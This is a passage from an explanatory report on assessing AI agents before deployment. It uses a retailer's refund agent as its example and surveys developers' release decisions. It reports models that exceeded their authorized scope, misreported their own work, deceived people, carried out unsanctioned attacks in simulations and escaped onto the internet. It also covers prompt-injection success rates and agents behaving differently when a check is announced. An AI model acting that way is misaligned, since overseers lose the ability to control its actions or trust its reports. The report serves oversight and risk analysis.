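| Success on cases of 15 to 60 minutes | The lower end of the 95% interval is above 85% |
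| Wrong payments the agent proposed | No more than 150 in the month, after allowing for errors that clerks missed |
| Known errors that clerks caught | At least 40 of 50 |
| Cost per completed task with the planned level of review | Below $6, including wrong payments |
| Successful injections | None |

If clerks who caught 80% of the known errors find 120 wrong payments, the true number is about 120 / 0.8 = 150. The interval around that catch rate, 67% to 89%, gives a range of about 135 to 180 for the true number. The retailer could narrow that range by having a second clerk independently decide a sample of the approved cases.

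The retailer can use the pilot's records to help choose a confidence threshold without running the agent again. The agent decides what to do before a clerk sees the case, so staff can work out afterwards which cases each threshold would have sent for review.

This works only if the pilot resembles what comes later. Zhao and colleagues warn that an agent told about a new check may behave differently before the check intervenes. In their experiments, announcing a check made their predictions wrong. The retailer's instructions to the agent therefore shouldn't mention that clerks are approving every refund this month.

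The clerk should also take over any case with a rejected payment. If the agent retries, the records will mix its ordinary behaviour with its responses to rejections.

Other extensions need their own evidence. The agent can handle cases longer than an hour only after a new test with at least 100 of them. A higher refund cap increases the possible loss, so it needs new approval from the finance director. The retailer should make one change at a time, or it won't know which one caused a new problem. The World Economic Forum recommends settling in advance what happens when the people responsible for operations and risk disagree. For this agent, the finance director's refusal should stand.

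### What would stop it

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* calls for clear criteria for withdrawing an agent as well as for releasing one. The table below lists the retailer's criteria.

| Event | Immediate response | Before the agent restarts |
|---|---|---|
| New model version | Stop the agent before the switch | Repeat the sandbox and injection tests on the new version |
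| New tool | Leave the tool disconnected | Update the register and exposure map, then attack the agent through the new tool |
| Successful injection | Stop the agent and revoke payment access | Find the route, block it in code and have the tester try it again |
| $1,100 of model spending in a day | The harness stops the agent and staff take new cases | An engineer explains the spending |
| Cost per completed task above $6 in any month after the first | Return the most expensive type of case to clerks | Show that the remaining cases cost less than $6 |

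As in the sandbox test, an injection counts as successful even if the harness blocks the resulting action. At the upper bound from that test, the retailer might have to stop the agent about once every four months. Clerks would then take on more than 300 cases a day, or about 63 hours of work. If the retailer cuts its staff as soon as the agent starts saving money, it will be under pressure to ignore its stopping rule.

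Old records can't replace new tests when the model changes. They show what would happen in cases where the new version acts exactly as the old one did, but not what would follow once it does something different. Zhao and colleagues found a similar problem when they changed the checks on a coding agent so that it could try again after a refusal. They couldn't tell from a log of 7,200 runs whether either of two such checks was acceptable. They could tell for both after rerunning only the blocked cases from saved states, which took half the agent calls of a full live test. If the retailer wants that option, its engineers have to save the state of each sandbox case in advance.

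Some changes need less work. If clerks' wages rise, the retailer only needs to recalculate the cost. If it finds an error in the answer key, it can rescore the saved runs, provided they contain everything the new key requires. Chatrath and colleagues reserve a full rerun for changes to the agent, its harness or tools, or the kind of work it does. By that rule, the start of holiday returns would require a full rerun even if the software stayed the same.

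## How risk assessments have affected real release decisions

The retailer's memo is worth writing only if a bad finding can change the finance director's decision. Ordinary companies rarely publish such decisions, so most of the public evidence comes from AI developers releasing their own products. Developers worry more about catastrophes than about wrong refunds, but like the finance director, they choose between a full release, a limited release and no release.

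| Product | What the tests found | What the company did |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT agent, July 2025 | No definitive evidence that it could help a novice cause severe biological harm, but enough doubt to prepare for it | Released it with extra safeguards |
| Claude for Chrome, August 2025 | 11.2% of prompt injections succeeded even with safeguards | Gave it to 1,000 subscribers first |
| GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | "Critical" ability to find and exploit security flaws | Released it with its most advanced cyber abilities restricted |
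| GPT-6.1 Astra, September 2026 | It exceeded its authorized scope and misreported its own work | Did not release it |

### Releases with conditions

ChatGPT agent could browse the web, run code and act in a user's accounts. Under OpenAI's threshold, an agent had "High" biological capability if it could meaningfully help a novice cause severe harm. OpenAI reported in the system card that it had no definitive evidence that ChatGPT agent met this threshold, but it applied the safeguards for that level as a precaution. It also switched off ChatGPT's memory in the agent at launch so that a prompt injection couldn't extract details from a user's earlier conversations. Under the company's rules, an internal Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations and OpenAI's leadership decides.

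Before the first preview of Claude for Chrome, its browser agent, Anthropic found that prompt injections succeeded 23.6% of the time without safeguards and 11.2% with them. It released the preview to 1,000 users. Anthropic opened the agent to everyone on its Max subscription plan in November 2025, when a different test, with a newer model and newer safeguards, gave a rate of 1.4%. Keeping the preview small limited how many people an attack could reach, but it didn't make an attack on any one user less likely to succeed. Staged release therefore works better for harms a company can repair, such as a wrong refund, than for those it can't, such as a leaked address.

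The risk assessment of GPT-6 Astra led OpenAI to limit who could use the model's advanced cyber abilities, though it still sold them. According to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*, the model was rated Critical because, with suitable tools and access, it could discover new security flaws and develop attacks on secure systems without a person directing each step. OpenAI made the public version refuse advanced cyber requests, and Axios reported that only a small group of testers would get the full abilities. In November, OpenAI released GPT-6 Cyber, also rated Critical, to a few vetted security customers. It planned to admit more within weeks, according to CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating*.

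Those restrictions address people misusing the model, but they don't stop the model from exceeding its own instructions. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested for this before Astra's release. Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns* reports that Astra completed an unsanctioned attack on a software supply chain in 29.2% of simulated runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol. In some runs, Astra continued after being told that anything not listed as in scope was off limits.

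OpenAI's own test of whether models go beyond their authorized target had ranked the two models in the opposite order. Both results could be accurate, because AISI ran its tests without OpenAI's standard safeguards and Astra may have detected that it was in a simulation. But a decision-maker who saw only one result could easily have misjudged which model stays within its limits.

### The model OpenAI held back

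On September 28, 2026, OpenAI said it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra as planned, because its own researchers had raised concerns. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (Beaumont, 2026, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*). She said it fell short in staying within scope and authorization, and in telling users what work it had done (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*).

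Most of the detail comes from a Wall Street Journal interview with Jain, which the blogger thezvi quotes at length in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*. The model was more deceptive than its predecessor and was not always honest about what it had or hadn't done. It also went ahead without asking permission, and at times used outside tools even when that might be unsafe.

Jain described a trade-off. According to Mint, the model had become less "lazy", meaning less inclined to slacken when a task got difficult. Training an agent to finish its task may make it more persistent but also more likely to overreach by looking for a way around whatever stops it. The retailer might create a mild version of this problem by telling its agent to close as many cases as it can.

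OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published on November 18, confirms that the company held the model back because it needed more time to meet its safety standards. The post says that the Safety Advisory Group may review such decisions and that a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board may oversee them. The press accounts don't name who made this decision or give any test scores or pass mark.

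They also disagree about whether OpenAI delayed the model or scrapped it, and both descriptions are partly right. OpenAI told the Journal that it hoped to train the same base model further, and Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on November 17, seven weeks later. The article gives no results for scope or honesty, so it doesn't show whether OpenAI had fixed the faults.

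GPT-6.1 Astra is the clearest example of an assessment changing a decision, because OpenAI cancelled a planned launch. In the other three cases, outsiders don't know what the company would have done without the tests. Anthropic, for example, might have started with 1,000 users whatever its injection rate was.

A company can still use a model that it withholds from the public. Exame's *Novas IAs já são poderosas demais para serem lançadas* (2026) cites a November 24 Axios report in which employees of OpenAI and Anthropic said that some unreleased models might never reach the public. Anthropic told Axios that keeping a model inside the company does not eliminate the risk. If the retailer's agent failed its tests but the refunds department kept it as a staff tool, the agent would still need a register of actions.

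### How a safety case argues

A test result supports a release only if an argument connects it to the claim that the release is safe. A safety case is a written version of that argument. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) traces the method to safety-critical industries, and *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) proposes that AI developers use it to explain why a system is safe enough to develop or deploy.

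The author makes one main claim about a system in a stated setting, breaks it into smaller claims that would together make it true, and gives evidence for each. Reviewers then look for ways each smaller claim could be false. Suppose the retailer's main claim is that its agent will not send one customer's data to a stranger.

| Supporting claim | Evidence | How it could be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The agent can open only the account that matches the sender's address | The harness blocks every attempt in the sandbox to open another customer's order | Someone forges the sender's address |
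| Replies go only to the address on that account | The harness blocks every attempt to write to a new address | A fraudster has already changed the address on the account |
| Data cannot leave by any other route | The engineers' map of outward channels | The engineers missed a channel |

The second claim covers the weakness in the first, because a forger gets no reply. A fraudster who has taken over a customer's account defeats both, so the retailer would have to add a claim about how it protects accounts or narrow the main claim. The third claim is the hardest to support because no number of blocked attempts can prove that the map is complete, so the main claim could be false even if every test in the table succeeded.

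OpenAI published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* on the day it announced the decision on GPT-6.1 Astra. The paper argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, the stage in which a model learns from scored attempts at tasks. OpenAI calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and concedes that matching the rigor of those in aviation or nuclear power will be hard.

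*OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a Chinese-language summary by 卜, describes the procedure. The case has to cover how the company trains the model to behave, contains it, and monitors it. A colleague from outside the group that wrote the case then looks for holes in the argument and separately estimates the risk in a dissent report, and the training team must respond. Senior leaders, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, review the result, and any one of them can veto the run. If nobody acknowledges a priority alert within a set time, training pauses automatically.

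The proposal is about training, so a model could pass this review and still be unfit for release. OpenAI's November post describes a wider process, with a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use and another before it goes to customers. People inside OpenAI hold all the vetoes, and their value depends on whether anyone uses them. The dissent report is probably the easiest part for the retailer to copy. Someone in finance could spend a day writing the best argument against releasing the agent, and the refunds manager would have to answer it in the memo.

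### Anthropic's risk reports and its promise to pause

Among AI developers' documents, Anthropic's risk reports are the closest equivalent to a recurring risk memo. They grew out of a trial in which Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) published *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* with an internal review and a review by METR. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in force since February 24, made the reports a regular requirement.

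Anthropic publishes a risk report every three to six months. Each report covers all its public models, plus internal models that could pose significantly greater risks. It describes how a catastrophe might happen, what the tests found, which safeguards are in place and how much risk remains. It must also include a judgment on whether the benefits justify that risk, which system cards don't have to include. Internal experts write the draft, other staff criticize it, and the chief executive and a designated Responsible Scaling Officer approve it. If Anthropic justifies going ahead largely on the grounds that rivals' models already pose similar risks, its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps choose the board, must also approve the report.

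The same policy weakened a promise in earlier versions that Anthropic would not train or deploy models without adequate safeguards, whatever its competitors did. Transformer's *The end of voluntary pauses* drew attention to the change in February. Anthropic now commits to a delay in two situations. In the first, it has or will soon have a highly capable model, and there is clear evidence that no competitor is close behind. In the second, every competitor with such a model can make a strong argument that it has contained catastrophic risk, and Anthropic will wait until it matches them.

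Neither commitment applies when a competitor with weak or unknown safeguards is close behind. Anthropic argues that if careful companies paused in that situation, the least careful ones would set the pace of development. That may be true, but every company in the race could make the same argument, and if they all did, none would pause.

Anthropic has since paused voluntarily. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* reports that on November 30 the company said it had paused the general release of new advanced models and moved the start of its next model's early training from November to January. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, described the six-week training delay as a proactive step and not a response to a particular risk. A company can end a voluntary pause whenever it likes, whereas the retailer's stopping rules are part of its approval.

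The second risk report, in August, shows what these documents can miss. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026), about 50,000 people working through outside vendors had used Anthropic's models for 11 months without the filters that block help with biological weapons. The setting that switched off the filters also switched off the logs. Anthropic later had a model screen the transcripts. Staff read the 62 flagged transcripts that didn't come from Anthropic's own teams or from deliberate attack exercises, and found no clearly concerning misuse.

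The February report had rated the risk "very low" without considering these platforms. Anthropic now says the risk was "low" at the time. The third row of the retailer's safety case has the same weakness, because tests of the listed routes can all pass even when someone has left a route out. Anthropic deserves credit for publishing the correction, but the gap had been open for almost a year by then.

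### Assessors who work for the seller

In all four release cases, the company that would profit from the release also judged whether it was safe. The people who write a risk report and the executives who approve it have an incentive to conclude that the risk is tolerable. The retailer's refunds manager has the same incentive.

Companies argue that insiders know the system best. Insiders raised the concerns about GPT-6.1 Astra, and OpenAI accepted a delay to its most advanced product. The delay is better evidence of sincerity than a policy document, because OpenAI gave up an earlier release. But one example doesn't show how many other concerns led to no change.

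Anthropic gave its model Claude Mythos 5 access to internal messages and documents and asked whether the draft of its August report left anything out. The Next Web reports that Claude found one section "more reassuring than the full record supports" and objected to the complete redaction of an informative incident. Anthropic called the criticisms fair and published them, but it did not rewrite the report to address them fully, and Claude had no authority to require changes.

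### Thresholds that move

A company can also avoid crossing a risk threshold by changing the threshold. The February version of Anthropic's policy set a threshold for models that could "significantly help" threat actors make novel chemical or biological weapons. The Next Web reports that by August the company had changed the test to whether a model could "functionally substitute" for scarce human expertise. According to the August report, Anthropic's models may give relevant threat actors significant uplift but do not meet the new threshold.

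A company can have good reasons to revise a threshold. Anthropic says in its policy that it cannot specify in detail which evaluations will show that a model has crossed one, and a vague phrase such as "significantly help" may not distinguish a dangerous model from a good textbook. But the timing of Anthropic's change is hard to defend, because its models may already have met the old wording. A company that has to change a threshold should report its results against both versions. If the retailer lowers its 85% pass mark after the pilot, the memo should show which types of case would have failed under the old mark.

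Whoever decides whether a model has crossed a threshold has some control over that threshold. Anthropic's policy requires outside review when a report covers a "highly capable" model and contains significant redactions. Anthropic itself decides whether a model is highly capable, based on whether it could compress two years of progress, at the 2018–2024 rate, into one. In November, METR concluded that Anthropic had made about two years of historical progress in the past year. In a comment quoted by thezvi, Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, said that after reading the study and the policy she thought Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. However, METR used the rate from March 2024 to October 2025 as its baseline, so its standard differs from the one in Anthropic's policy.

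### Redacted evidence

METR's November study is also the best example of how redaction limits an outside check. According to Infobae (2026), METR worked with Anthropic's internal data from August 12 to October 29 to find out how much AI was speeding up the company's research. In return for access, METR agreed that Anthropic could remove any non-public information from the published version. METR submitted a report of about 100 pages, and The Indian Express (2026) quotes METR as saying that Anthropic "redacted a majority of the evidence we found most informative".

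Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepted that the missing details made METR's work harder to check. He said they were commercially sensitive and could show other companies how to develop AI faster. The second reason deserves some weight, because publishing ways to speed up AI development could increase the risk that METR was studying. But Anthropic, which benefits from the secrecy, also decided how much of it was necessary.

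Other reports have been less heavily redacted. When METR (2025) reviewed Anthropic's pilot report, it found the redactions justified on balance. In its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), METR examined the use of agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and said the companies had withheld nothing important to its conclusions, apart from exceptions it noted.

Under the November terms, METR could still disclose that some material was missing and whether its findings depended on it. The retailer can ask its vendor for the same arrangement. If the vendor won't share its full test report, an outside engineer could read it under a confidentiality agreement and tell the retailer whether the withheld parts affect the conclusion.

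### Documents that justify decisions already made

Anthropic's reports cover models that are already in use, and the company doesn't produce a new one for every release. The August report appeared on August 14 and covered events only up to July 15. Outside reviews can come even later. METR (2026) published its review of one section of the February report on May 8, when the models had been in use for months. It concluded that the section did not adequately support its conclusion. Among other faults, the section relied on a staff survey that METR considered weak evidence about the overall level of risk.

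A worse rating doesn't necessarily change a release either. When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5.1 in September, it rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as "low", up from "very low". In the system card, Anthropic attributes the change to greater uncertainty after incidents in cybersecurity evaluations. The release was consistent with the company's policy, which doesn't treat a low risk as a reason to stop, but it is hard to name a decision that the new rating changed.

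Several of the largest interruptions in 2026 followed incidents rather than scheduled assessments. Anthropic paused some training after its agents took unauthorized actions during tests (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*). OpenAI stopped training its most capable models after one of them found a way onto the internet. It resumed on October 1 with internet access cut off (Singh, *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access*). Earlier assessments had not prevented either problem.

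Even a late report can be useful. It commits the company to a written account that reviewers can later prove wrong, as happened with Anthropic's February rating, and it can influence the next release. Tests can also come early enough for a company to cancel a launch, as happened with GPT-6.1 Astra.

An outsider can look for three signs that an assessment came before the decision: a pass mark set in advance, a record of failed versions, and at least one part of the plan that changed because of a finding. In the retailer's memo, the plan changed so that the agent no longer handled cases over an hour. That change would be less reassuring if the finance director had announced the launch date before the tests began.

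### Outside evaluators, the White House accord and Illinois

Outside reviewers have found problems that companies missed. Singh reports that METR and Redwood Research discovered several new vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal systems in October. METR has also widened its work from single models to whole companies, an aim it set out in its *Progress Report* (2025). But METR can examine only what a company agrees to show it, and it cannot stop a release.

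Anthropic's policy tries to protect reviewers' independence. A reviewing organization may not hold a financial interest in Anthropic or depend entirely on its goodwill, and Anthropic must let it publish criticism. The policy asks reviewers to comment publicly within 30 days of receiving a report, so the review may finish after the board and the trust have seen the report, though Anthropic says it will work towards completing the review first. The trust can request an outside review of a risk report but had not done so for the August one (thezvi, 2026, *Anthropic Risk Report*). A separate yearly review checks whether Anthropic followed its own procedures, but following them doesn't guarantee that a released model is safe.

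In September 2026, six companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, signed a White House accord that calls for internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. The accord is voluntary and not enforceable in court. Amodei has since called for mandatory testing by government agencies or third parties, and for risk assessments that cover models used only inside the companies. thezvi reports that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic also plan to set up a joint standards body by early 2027.

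Illinois has passed a law on audits of AI developers. A legal duty is stronger than the voluntary accord because a company can't abandon it when an audit becomes inconvenient. The value of either kind of audit still depends on who chooses and pays the auditor, whether the auditor sees the unredacted evidence, and what happens after a bad result. An audit of the model's developer would be of little help to the retailer, since the auditor would not look at the retailer's refund policy or payment limits.

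Laws are also turning voluntary documents into compliance records. In May, OpenAI (2026) published a framework explaining how its safety practices align with California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. Legal duties make it harder to skip an assessment, but they may encourage companies to write for a regulator rather than for the person making the decision.

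### Evidence from ordinary organizations

None of the research described so far shows that organizations have fewer agent incidents if they write a risk assessment first. None of those studies compared companies that wrote memos with similar companies that didn't. The evidence for individual controls is better. Engineers can test whether a harness blocks a $201 refund, and the approval experiments measured how many bad actions people caught.

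Comparing incident counts between companies that write risk assessments and those that don't would be misleading. Careful companies are more likely to write assessments, and they would probably have fewer incidents anyway. They also keep better logs, so they may report more incidents even if they have fewer. A convincing study would randomly choose which of a group of similar teams write an assessment, count incidents the same way in all of them, and record how much each agent was used. Without usage figures, researchers couldn't tell whether incidents fell because an agent became safer or because the team stopped using it.

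A single retailer can't run such a study, but it can find out whether its own memo was useful. After each incident the agent causes, someone should check whether the memo listed that risk and whether the planned control worked. If most incidents come from risks the memo didn't mention, the refunds manager should change how the next memo is written before asking the finance director to approve more authority for the agent.
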